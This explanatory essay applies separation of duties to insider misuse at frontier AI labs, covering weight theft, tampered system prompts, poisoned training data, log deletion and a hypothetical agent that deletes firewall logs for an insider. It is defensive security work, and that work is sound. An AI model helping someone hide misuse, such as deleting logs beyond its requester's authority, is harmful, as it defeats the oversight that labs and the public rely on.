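# Separation of Duties Against Insider Misuse of Frontier AI Models

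## What separation of duties is and what lab insiders can misuse

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete and conceal it alone. Banks, auditors and government agencies use it against fraud, and usually call it segregation of duties. It has a newer application at companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Staff at these companies work with models that are unavailable to the public, some of which could help a person break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon.

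Insiders are people with authorized access to a lab's systems or premises, including employees, contractors and vendors' staff. An outside attacker has to get past a login or a locked door and may set off an alarm, but an insider is already allowed in, and their misuse can look like normal work. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, says that traditional security tools struggle to tell an employee who downloads 50 files for a weekend presentation from one who is stealing them. The problem is probably worse at an AI lab, where a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus types much the same questions as a colleague who wants the answer. Keeping outsiders out doesn't stop that colleague, so the lab has to limit what authorized access allows and make sure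 someone other than the user can see how it was used.

### Kinds of access to a model

Labs grant different kinds of access to their models separately. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each lab separately count the employees and contractors who can send requests to an internal model, fine-tune it (train it further on new data), and reach its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also recommends counting the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

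The simplest kind of misuse is ordinary use of an unreleased model, through a chat window or a program that sends it requests. Labs often use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. That model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. During such a period, an insider could plan an attack with a model that the target's defenders may not have. The added danger depends on how much more capable the internal model is than public ones, and Delaney and colleagues accept that a negligible gap would be evidence of safety. The lab also keeps some control over ordinary use, because the model stays on its machines and it can log requests and close the insider's account.

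A version without safeguards removes one more obstacle to misuse, the model's own refusal to help. Labs have good reasons to make these "helpful-only" versions. Anthropic, for example, used one in a trial of how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, because a model that refuses shows little about what it can do. A helpful-only version is a typical restricted model, meaning a model, or a version with safeguards removed, that only named people may use. Permission to fine-tune gives nearly the same access, because further training can remove the safeguards from an ordinary version.

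Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the lab's safeguards, and the lab can no longer log the requests or close the account. An insider may need only a storage credential (a key, token or account that gives access to the stored weights). Delaney and colleagues include the weights of retired models in their count if those models are still highly capable. This is sensible because a lab's attention tends to shift to the next model while the old files remain.

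Insiders can also tamper with the instructions, code and data that shape a model's behavior. A developer normally places a hidden text, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and one edit to it can change the answers that millions of people receive. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit of this kind for off-topic political posts by its chatbot Grok in May 2025. An insider who can alter training code or data can do slower damage. Delaney and colleagues describe how such a person could poison the data for the next model or corrupt the automated graders that score it, with effects that compound and are hard to detect. This risk grows as labs hand more of their own research to their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research among the "privileged tasks" for internal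 models. Anyone who controls the instructions of a model that does these tasks has some influence over its successors.

### Malicious, negligent and coerced insiders

American organizations are most likely to encounter guidance on this subject from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines the threat by authorized access and harm to the organization, whether the harm results from malice, complacency or accident. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists malicious conduct, negligence and unintentional actions as covered by the new edition. Aviv Nahum of the security vendor Above Security, who spoke to Alger, also includes insiders who have been compromised or coerced.

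Malicious insiders act on purpose, and Delaney and colleagues mention personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state as motives. Negligent insiders mean no harm. An engineer might paste a storage credential into a shared document, or a manager might give a whole contractor team access because naming individuals takes too long. Coerced insiders knowingly act against their will, for example because an intelligence service is threatening a relative. To address coercion, Delaney and colleagues propose training in recognizing such approaches and a confidential channel for reporting them.

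Separation of duties works differently on malicious, negligent and coerced insiders. A malicious insider has to recruit an accomplice, and each attempt risks being reported to security. With a negligent insider, the second person has a chance to catch the mistake. The benefit may be largest for an insider under threat, because someone who cannot export the weights alone is less useful to whoever is making the threat. Separation of duties does not stop a patient intelligence service with several recruits. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for the security standard it then applied.

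Executives are insiders too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises the concern that internal systems could concentrate power within a lab, or that insiders could misuse them without outside oversight. A control that applies only to junior staff does not address that concern.

Authorized disclosure of safety concerns is not misuse, even if it badly hurts the company. An employee may, for example, use a legal channel to tell a regulator that the lab skipped a safety test. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, protects certain lab employees who report serious dangers this way. Copying the weights to prove that security is poor is misuse, however good the motive, because the copy is outside the lab's control and anyone who steals it can run it. What the person took, and by what route, is a better test of misuse than the person's motive or the lab's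 embarrassment. Defining misuse by harm to the organization would let the lab decide which disclosures count as misuse, and managers have an interest in counting too many. The people who investigate misuse should therefore not report to managers whom a disclosure might concern.

### The four duties that accountants keep apart

Accounting has the most settled guidance on which parts of a task to divide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, sets the rules for US federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. It lists four responsibilities to place with different people: authorizing transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling any related assets. They are divided so that "no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event." This edition, issued in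 May 2025, replaces the 2014 one and applies from fiscal year 2026.

The Green Book adapts a private framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Five professional bodies of accountants, auditors and financial executives sponsor COSO, and its framework is the main one among private companies. COSO divides the work into recording transactions, authorizing and approving them, and handling the related asset. GAO's list adds review as a separate duty. In COSO's example, a manager who authorizes sales on credit should not also keep the customer accounts or handle the incoming cash, because a person with all of those jobs could invent a sale without anyone finding out.

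The same division carries over to a lab with little strain.

| Duty | In a credit sale | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | A manager approves the sale | An approver grants a named person use of a restricted model |
| Custody | A cashier handles the money | An infrastructure team holds the storage credentials for the weights |
| Recording | A bookkeeper keeps the customer accounts | A logging team keeps the record of who used which model, and when |
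| Review | An auditor compares the accounts with the cash | An investigator or outside evaluator compares use with approvals |

An engineer who could approve their own request for a helpful-only model, use it, and then delete the log entries would be in the same position as the manager with the invented sale. The last row is more complicated because an outside evaluator, an independent organization that tests the lab's models or investigates its incidents, depends on a lab employee for access and information. That employee, the evaluation liaison, can influence what the evaluator sees, so a lab has to decide who may hold the job.

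GAO warns that managers can override controls, and that separation reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because two or more employees can still collude. COSO adds that small organizations may not have enough people to divide the work properly, and recommends an alternative control in that case. For example, if a salesperson must be able to change the price file, someone with no connection to sales should periodically check which prices changed and why. A lab with thousands of employees can have the same problem if only three of them understand the storage system.

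### Barings Bank

The collapse of Barings in February 1995 is the standard example of what happens when one person holds duties that should be separated. Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, was destroyed by trading at Barings Futures Singapore, an indirect subsidiary that dealt on Singaporean and Japanese exchanges (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors*, 1995). The official inquiry produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, set out its findings in the House of Commons on the day it was published (Hansard, 1995).

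Nick Leeson joined the Singapore subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which processed the trades, so he could take a position in the market and control the records that would have exposed it. He began making unauthorized trades and concealing them almost at once. The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then roughly quadrupled in eight weeks to a final £827 million.

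In 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended in writing that Leeson, as a trader, should not be responsible for the back office, but the bank did not act on the advice. Coopers and Lybrand Singapore, which audited the Singapore subsidiary, considered the controls there satisfactory. Clarke found this hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation of duties.

The inquiry's findings about London show that dividing duties is not enough. Most of the cash to cover Leeson's losses came from head office, which had custody of the funds and could have stopped him. London sent the money without independently checking his requests or trying to match them to known trades. Management believed it was lending more than £300 million to clients, against collateral of about £31 million, and did not ask why. Barings thus failed in two ways. It let one man in Singapore hold duties that it should have divided,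 and where duties were divided between Singapore and London, the people in London did no checking. A lab that moves its storage credentials to a separate team fixes only the first failure if that team approves every request it receives.

Legal obstacles in Singapore kept some documents from the Board's inquiry, Leeson declined to cooperate, and the Board could not determine whether he acted alone. The case is good evidence that combining duties in one person makes concealment easy, but weaker evidence about what a determined group could have done if the duties had been separated.

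### From accounting to computers and AI labs

Computer scientists reached a related idea while working on the problem of shared machines. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that the biggest complication in such a system is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. Two of their eight design principles apply to insiders. Least privilege means that every user and program should have only the privileges the job requires. Separation of privilege means that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. They credit the two-key observation to Roger Needham and compare it with a bank's safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon.

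They also point out that the list of people who may read a file is not enough to determine whether a user called O'Hara can read it, since he may be able to change the list, or change who may change it. The number of people who can gain access to a model's weights can therefore be much larger than the access list suggests.

Saltzer and Schroeder also noticed a weakness in relying on records. A clever attacker on a computer can undo the damage and erase the traces, unlike a thief who forces open a filing cabinet. Theft of model weights can also be hard to detect. COSO advises companies to count cash and inventory periodically and compare the totals with the books, which works because stolen cash is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. The log may be the only evidence, so it is very important that the person with the storage credential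 cannot edit it.

The accountants' version of separation of duties entered computer security in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney compared military data security, which is mostly about keeping secrets, with commercial practice, which is more about keeping records correct. They treated separation of duty as central to commercial security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their paper prompted a workshop in Massachusetts that October, co-sponsored by the National Bureau of Standards. A lab needs both the military and commercial approaches, because its weights must stay secret and its system prompt, training code and logs must stay correct.

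For frontier AI, the reference point is the *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It has separate entries for separation of duties and quorum-based access. Separation of duties means dividing tasks so that no person or team can carry out operations with a broad impact on the whole system. Quorum-based access requires two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks. The Forum's definition of separation of duties is looser than GAO's because it is based on how widely an action affects the system, not on whether the same person could also hide it. Copying one file of weights has little effect on the system it came from, so the definition may not cover it. For insider threats, the brief recommends least privilege, quorum-based controls and monitoring, but does not repeat separation of duties. It presents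 its practices as a starting point that may not suit every firm.

These measures are easy to confuse, and a lab can have one without the others. Least privilege gives each person only the access their current work needs. An engineer who tests a restricted model for six weeks can send it requests during that time but can never read its weights. But least privilege doesn't change which duties a job includes. If Leeson's job was to run the Singapore office, it required both trading and settlement, and a strict application of least privilege would have left him with both. Separation of duties governs how duties are divided between jobs. At a lab, it would mean that the manager who grants the engineer access cannot alter the log of what the engineer does with it.

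Dual authorization is a narrower, technical rule that an action runs only after two different authorized people approve it. For example, a lab might block any export of model weights until two administrators confirm it. A quorum extends the rule to larger groups, such as any three of seven keyholders. The rule covers only the export itself, so it doesn't stop the same two administrators from deleting the record an hour later. It also fails if one of them habitually confirms whatever the other submits, which is the problem Barings had with its transfers from London.

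## Deciding which duties no one person may hold together

An organization that follows the US government's catalog of security controls must separate duties, but it has to choose which ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalog as *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-5 leaves a blank for the duties that need separation, which the organization must identify and document. The organization must also define access permissions in its systems to support that separation.

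The discussion attached to AC-5 narrows the choice a little. An organization should separate its main work from support functions, give different support functions to different people, and not let security staff who administer access control also administer audit. It should also consider all of its systems together, because violations can span several of them. The point about multiple systems is new since the previous edition, according to Open Security Architecture, an online catalog of controls. NIST last updated its own catalog in August 2025 and did not change AC-5. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", so the control is mainly a defense against an insider who acts alone.

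### From harmful outcomes to real accounts

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) suggests first identifying a sensitive task, then the permissions it needs, and then deciding how many people it should take. At a lab, the full procedure has five steps.

1. List the harmful outcomes, and include the concealment in each. "An engineer copies unreleased weights and nobody can trace the copy" is a better entry than "weight theft", which would lead the lab to look only at its storage system.
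2. List the permissions each outcome needs. For the copied weights, these include reading the files, sending them outside the network and deleting the log entries.
3. Mark every combination of permissions that lets one person both cause the outcome and hide it.
4. Assign the permissions to roles, which are named bundles of permissions that go with a job, so that no role contains a marked combination.
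5. Work out what each real account can do, and look for the marked combinations there.

Mistakes in the list of permissions are easy to make and hard to notice later. A list that is too long weakens the control. If four permissions are enough to steal the weights, but the lab lists five and forbids anyone to hold all five, a person with only those four passes the check. Each list should contain only the permissions required for the outcome, and if there are two routes to the same outcome, the lab needs two lists.

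Indirect permissions cause the opposite problem, because the list looks complete but people hold more permissions than it shows. Li and colleagues assume, to simplify the mathematics, that having one permission never implies having another. Real systems routinely break this assumption, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example of a user who can't read a file but can change the list of people who may. For the check, anyone who can add members to a group (a named set of accounts that share permissions) holds all the group's permissions, and an administrator who can reset a colleague's login holds all the colleague's permissions.

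The last step takes the most work. An organization chart shows people's jobs, but their accounts may allow them to do much more. AC-2, NIST's account management control, therefore requires organizations to specify users' group and role membership, review accounts at set intervals, and notify account managers when a person transfers or no longer needs access. The Frontier Model Forum's measures against insider threats likewise include accurate, up-to-date records of employees' credentials and permissions.

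### Which lab roles conflict

The accountants' four duties correspond to four roles at a lab. An access approver handles authorization, deciding who may use, modify or export a model. A storage custodian has custody and holds the storage credentials. A log keeper handles recording, and the evaluation liaison handles review. The table should also include the researcher who uses a restricted model, a role that matches none of the accounting duties, because many kinds of misuse start with an ordinary user.

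| Roles held by one person | Rating | Reason, and compensating control if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Access approver and log keeper | Incompatible | Could give an account access, then delete the record of the grant and of what the account did |
| Storage custodian and log keeper | Incompatible | Could copy the weights and erase what may be the only evidence |
| Researcher and log keeper | Incompatible | Could misuse a restricted model and delete the requests |
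| Log keeper and evaluation liaison | Incompatible | Could alter records before passing them to the evaluator, who would have no original to compare |
| Access approver and storage custodian | Incompatible | Could approve an export and carry it out, leaving a log of a properly approved export |
| Access approver and researcher | Tolerable | Could approve their own request, so the system must send it to another approver |
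| Storage custodian and researcher | Tolerable | Can already copy the weights and run the model elsewhere, so permission to use it adds little; someone else must approve the use |
| Access approver and evaluation liaison | Tolerable | Could keep a bad approval from the evaluator, so the log keeper should send the list of approvals directly |
| Storage custodian and evaluation liaison | Tolerable | Could give the evaluator a different version of the model, so someone else must confirm the version |
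| Researcher and evaluation liaison | Tolerable | Could steer the evaluator away from their own work, so the evaluator needs a second contact |
| Access approver who can read usage logs but not change them | Harmless | Reading a log hides nothing, and the approver can see whether people still use the access they asked for |
| Keeper of usage logs and keeper of storage logs | Harmless | Both roles could hide misuse, but neither can cause it |

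NIST's text directly supports only the first row. COSO advises that the manager who authorizes credit sales should not handle the cash, which supports assigning access approval and storage custody to different people. The other ratings are judgments about whether someone holding both duties could cause an outcome and hide it, and a lab with unusual systems might reasonably rate some of them differently.

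The log keeper appears in four of the five incompatible pairs. Most of the tolerable pairs also depend on a reliable log, because a compensating control is of little use if the person it restrains can edit the log. A small lab with only enough staff to separate one duty should probably make the log keeper independent of everyone else.

### The k-user rule

A table of pairs can miss a person who gradually collects three or four permissions that look harmless two at a time. Li and colleagues give a general rule that covers combinations of any size. Take a task that needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and choose a number k that is at least 2 and at most n. The rule is that no group of fewer than k users may hold all n permissions between them. It is enough to check groups of exactly k − 1 users, because if no group of that size has everything, no smaller group does either. In symbols, every choice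 of users u₁ to uₖ₋₁ must satisfy

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

where perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds, ∪ combines sets, and ⊉ means "does not contain all of".

Setting k = 2 means that completing the task takes at least two people, and k = 3 means it takes at least three. Li and colleagues give the example of a company that orders goods, records the invoice, confirms the delivery and pays. Requiring a different person for each of the four steps may be too restrictive, so they set k = 3 for the whole task and k = 2 for ordering and paying. In their example, Alice can confirm deliveries and pay, while Bob can order and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, so the company meets the k = 2 rule. But Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them, so it fails the k = 3 rule.

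Li and colleagues prove that checking the rule is coNP-complete in general. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation once someone identifies the group, but no known method always finds such a group, or rules one out, in a reasonable time as the number of users and permissions grows. The proof uses set covering, the problem of deciding whether some B sets in a collection together contain every item. If each item is a permission and each set is one user's permissions, a group of B users who together hold every permission is a solution. A fast method for checking the rule with k = B + 1 would therefore also solve set covering, which computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

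This result should not worry a lab, because its k is small. For k = 2, a program only has to check once whether each user holds all n permissions. For k = 3, a lab with 5,000 accounts has about 12.5 million pairs to check, which is little work for a computer. The lab can also merge accounts that hold the same relevant permissions. Five permissions allow at most 31 non-empty combinations, however many people work there, and these make only 465 pairs. Most of the effort goes into collecting accurate data on what every account can do, including permissions that come through groups.

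### A lab that passes on paper

A hypothetical lab wants to prevent anyone from copying its newest weights without leaving a trace. It finds that the theft would require five permissions: approving an export, reading the weights, sending large files outside the network, deleting storage log entries, and closing the security alert triggered by a large transfer. Six people have jobs that involve some part of this process.

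| Person | Job | Permissions on the organization chart | Permissions of the real account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Access manager | Approve | Approve |
| Boris | Storage engineer | Read, send | Approve, read, send, delete, close |
| Carla | Network engineer | Send | Send |
| Dmitri | Logging engineer | Delete | Delete |
| Elif | Security analyst | Close | Close |
| Farid | Research engineer | Read | Read |

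On the organization chart, nobody holds more than two of the five permissions. Only Amara can approve, only Dmitri can delete log entries and only Elif can close alerts, so a theft would need all three of them. Someone would also have to read the weights and send them out. Boris can do both, so the smallest group that could carry out the theft has four people. The chart therefore passes the rule for k = 2, 3 and 4.

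The real accounts fail at k = 2. A year earlier, the lab moved its weights to a new storage system and created a temporary group for the engineers who did the work. Members could approve exports, because thousands of files had to move. They could also delete log entries, to clear out the test runs, and close alerts, because the bulk copying set off so many. Boris joined the group, and nobody removed him when the move ended. With the two permissions from his job and the three from the group, he can steal the weights and hide the theft by himself.

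Nobody at this lab did anything malicious, and each of the three extra permissions had a sensible purpose at the time. A manager who reviewed Boris's access by job title would miss the problem, which appears only when someone adds up his permissions from every source.

Removing Boris from the group fixes his account, but the lab should also delete the group. Otherwise, the next storage engineer to join it would be in the same position. The lab also needs to find out who can add members. If Boris owns the group, he can restore his own membership, and the check should still count all five permissions as his.

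A pass-or-fail check also hides near misses. If the group had not included permission to close alerts, Boris would have passed with four of the five permissions, and one mistaken grant would have given him the fifth. The lab would notice him earlier with a report that ranks people by how few permissions they lack.

### Mutually exclusive roles

Access-control software usually enforces separation by making certain roles mutually exclusive. An administrator declares that nobody may be both a storage engineer and a log keeper, and the software then blocks anyone who has one role from getting the other. More generally, a rule can bar users from holding t or more roles out of a set of m. These rules are quick to enforce because the software only has to check the roles of the person receiving a new one. They also suit large organizations, which tend to have far fewer roles than users. Li and colleagues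 cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

But a system can enforce exclusive roles and still break the k-user rule, because exclusive roles restrict which roles a person has, not which permissions people hold. Boris would pass the exclusion between storage engineers and log keepers, since he never became a log keeper and could delete log entries only through the temporary group. No exclusion between roles can help if a single role contains every permission needed for the theft. Li and colleagues warn that exclusions can also stop working when an administrator changes a role's permissions.

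They also prove that it is hard in general to determine whether a set of exclusions enforces the k-user rule, even in what they call arguably the simplest case, where every exclusion covers two roles and k is 2. They found this "quite surprising", because the literature had relied on exclusive roles for years without questioning the method. In practice, a lab can translate the question into a list of true-or-false conditions and give it to a standard solver, which answers most such problems efficiently. The lab needs to repeat this only when the permissions or hierarchy of its roles change, not every time it hires someone.

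A lab can reasonably use both methods. Exclusive roles block a bad assignment before it takes effect, and regularly checking every account's permissions catches the cases that the exclusions miss. If the lab could use only one, the direct check would be better, because it is easy for small k and would have found Boris.

### Static and dynamic separation

Mutually exclusive roles are a form of static separation, under which nobody may hold two conflicting permissions. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both permissions but not use both on the same request. To enforce this, the system records who performed each step and checks that history before it lets anyone perform the next one.

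Suppose only four people at a lab understand a restricted model well enough to judge requests for it, and all four use it in their own research. A static rule would force some of them to give up either the research or the approvals. Under a dynamic rule, each of them can approve the others' requests but not their own. The same choice applies to code changes. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risk in software supply chains, gives the example of barring contracted developers from moving code they wrote into production. A lab could do this statically, by barring contractors from moving any code into production, or dynamically, by blocking only the person who wrote the code.

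Dynamic separation works only if the system can correctly identify which actions belong to the same request. An insider might get around this by submitting a request under a colleague's name, or by getting approval for a small export and then enlarging it. Dynamic rules are poorly suited to the log keeper, who can delete a log entry weeks after the misuse and outside any request. Static separation is therefore safer for the incompatible pairs in the conflict table, while dynamic separation suits an access approver who also does research.

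Static separation has its own gap, which appears when people change roles. Li and colleagues describe an employee who places an order, loses permission to order, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. At a lab, an engineer might request an export on Friday, move to the approval team on Monday, and approve their own pending request. The lab can close this gap by canceling a person's open requests when they change roles, or by keeping a history for those requests, as a dynamic rule would.

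Buyers of access-control software should also check what a vendor means by "dynamic". The American standard for role-based access control uses the term for a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't enforce separation of duties, because a user can do half the task in one role, log out, and log back in with the other role to finish it. The session rule is useful for least privilege, because it limits what a person can do at any one moment, but a lab can't rely on it to separate duties.

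### Service accounts and AI agents

The k-user rule counts people, but many accounts at a lab belong to programs. A service account might let a backup program read the weights every night and send a copy to another site. An engineer who can edit that program could change where the copy goes, and so effectively holds permission both to read the weights and to send them. A check that treats the service account as one more user will miss this. The lab should add a service account's permissions to those of every person who can control it, whether by using its password or key, changing the program's code or settings, or resetting the account's login.

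Shared accounts need the same treatment, which is harder because the log may not show which person used them. NIST suggests that organizations may wish to prohibit these accounts, and requires a process for changing their credentials when someone leaves the group. Until the credentials are changed, a former member can still use the account and should be included in the count.

AI agents make the counting harder. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions, such as editing files or approving routine requests. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes agents that run without active user interaction from agents that act on a user's behalf and carry that user's identity. Many agents log in as the user. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, says that an agent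 using a person's credentials is indistinguishable from that person in every audit log. Its members report that some insurance companies' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

An agent that runs on an engineer's credentials counts as that engineer, so it cannot be the second person for dual authorization, even if the software records two separate approvals. If Boris requests an export and an agent on his account approves it, only Boris has approved it.

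Giving the agent its own account solves only part of this problem. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Reviewers can then see from the log that an agent acted, and for whom. But if Boris can tell the agent to approve his request, the approval is still his, and a second approval is useful only if the requester cannot control it.

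People other than an agent's owner may be able to use its permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across the system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the insider could not have done directly. The check should count everyone who can give an agent instructions as holding all of its permissions, unless the agent's system checks each action against the permissions of the person who asked for it.

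A shared agent can restore access that the lab has removed. Suppose the invented lab takes away Boris's three extra permissions by removing him from the old group, and Elif then sets up an agent that can close security alerts and takes requests from any engineer. Boris can close alerts again through the agent, without any change to his own account. If Dmitri sets up a similar agent to tidy the storage logs, Boris regains a second permission and lacks only the permission to approve exports, which he needs for the theft.

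The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have separate roles with clear boundaries, run where they cannot write to logs, and be unable to change their own privileges. They also recommend that the organization keep a registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running. This comparison matters because some agents create others to do parts of a task, and the lab has to trace each of those back to a person too.

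The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human approve high-stakes actions as well. A group of agents doesn't separate duties if one person controls them all. Even when different teams control them, agents built on the same model might all approve the same misleading request. An agent run by the security team could still reject obviously bad requests, provided the requester cannot change its instructions. But the lab needs two people to each examine any request to export model weights.

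Standards for linking agents to people are still unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a human must approve its actions, and how to trace those actions back to the person who authorized them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In the meantime, if a lab cannot tell who controls an agent, the cautious choice is to treat its permissions as held by everyone who might control it.

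## Granting access to models and permission to change them

A lab can find people like Boris by adding up the permissions on every account, but only after they have had too much access for a while. It can prevent much of this build-up by giving each new grant a reason, an end date and a person, other than the user, who can revoke it.

### One request from start to end

Suppose Farid, the research engineer at the invented lab, wants to measure how much a new model helps people with virology protocols. He needs the helpful-only version for six weeks. In his request, he names the model, the experiment and the end date. He asks only for permission to query the model, not to fine-tune it or read its weights.

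Grace, Farid's line manager, confirms that the experiment exists and that he is working on it. Henrik, the model's owner, is responsible for how the lab uses it and decides whether the experiment needs a version without safeguards. Amara, the access manager, checks what else Farid's account can do and gives a second approval. The lab's login system then adds Farid to the list of permitted users and automatically removes him six weeks later. During those six weeks, an access reviewer checks that he still needs access. If Farid hasn't used the model for three weeks, the reviewer asks why and can end his access early.

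| Step | Who does it | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Farid | None, because asking gives him nothing |
| Confirm the need | Grace, his line manager | Cannot be Farid |
| Approve | Henrik, the model owner, and Amara, the access manager | Neither can be Farid, and neither can edit the list of users directly |
| Switch on | The login system, or the administrator who runs it | Cannot approve requests |
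| Expire | The login system, on the date in the request | Farid cannot move the date |
| Re-check | An access reviewer | Cannot have approved the access or switched it on |
| Remove early | Grace, Henrik, Amara or the reviewer | None, because one person is enough |

The separation between approving access and switching it on is easy to overlook. The administrator of the login system can usually add any account to any list, so Henrik's and Amara's decisions bind only people who use the request form. The lab can configure the system to reject any addition that lacks an approved request. It should also have the reviewer take the list of users from the login system itself, because an account that an administrator added secretly won't appear among the requests.

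One person can remove access alone because wrongly removing it does much less harm than wrongly leaving it in place. If Grace ends Farid's access by mistake, he loses a day's work. However, removing the access of someone who watches for misuse should immediately notify a second person, because someone planning a theft would benefit from locking Dmitri out of the logs or Elif out of the security alerts.

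An extension of access should count as a new request. Otherwise, someone approved for six weeks can extend their access to a year by clicking "renew".

### Line manager, model owner or security team

Grace knows Farid's work better than anyone else in the approval chain, and she will know when the experiment finishes. But she may know little about what the model can do, and she shares his deadline. If the experiment is running late, she has a reason to ask for broader access than it needs.

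Henrik is better placed to judge the danger because he knows which safeguards this version lacks and whether an ordinary version would do. However, a model's owner often leads the team that built it, so many requests will come from his own colleagues, and he wants people to use the model. Henrik also can't see the rest of Farid's permissions. If Farid had joined a temporary group that could delete log entries, Henrik would approve the request without knowing that it gave Farid a dangerous combination of permissions.

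Amara can see that combination, and no research deadline depends on her answer. But she can't easily tell a good virology experiment from a pretext. If every request goes to her, she will probably approve whatever the managers have already confirmed.

For ordinary use of an internal model, a line manager's approval is probably enough, as long as software checks for forbidden combinations of permissions. Access to a restricted model warrants approval from the line manager, the model owner and the security team, with each answering only the question they are equipped to answer. A lab that can spare only one approver for restricted models should choose the model owner, since the model's capabilities are the reason for the restriction. The security team should then be able to revoke any grant afterwards.

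When an approver requests access or permission, someone else needs to decide. Henrik's request should go to another model's owner. An executive's request should follow the same process as Farid's, and the deciding approval should come from someone whose pay and promotion the executive doesn't control. This may be a board member or a security chief who reports to the board.

### Stricter terms for restricted models

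The purpose stated in an access request is useful only if someone else can check it against the log. "Safety research" would cover nearly anything that Farid typed. If the request instead lists the protocols he is testing, the reviewer can notice if he spends a week asking about something else.

Approvers should grant access to named people, never to a team. If they grant it to "the biology evaluation team", whoever manages the team's membership decides who gets access, and that person may not know that adding a colleague also gives them a model without safeguards. The lab also has to record enough about each person to determine later whose access to remove. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic lacked a reliable way to verify its users' nationality, according to the Washington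 Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). A helpful-only version would have far fewer users than those models did, but a lab still couldn't remove a category of people without a record of who belongs to it.

Shared accounts defeat the named-user rule, so a lab should prohibit them for restricted models. Access should last only as long as the task requires, so a grant for a two-day test should expire after two days.

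People can also use a restricted version by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than its standard ones. The safe default is for every internal tool to use the protected version unless a named person on the list deliberately selects the restricted one.

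Labs can lose track of all these terms when a safeguard is a setting that someone can switch off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations with a model, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them.

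A model without these classifiers may still refuse a dangerous request, so it isn't necessarily a helpful-only model. But it lacks a safeguard, and nobody had chosen 50,000 named people to use it. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

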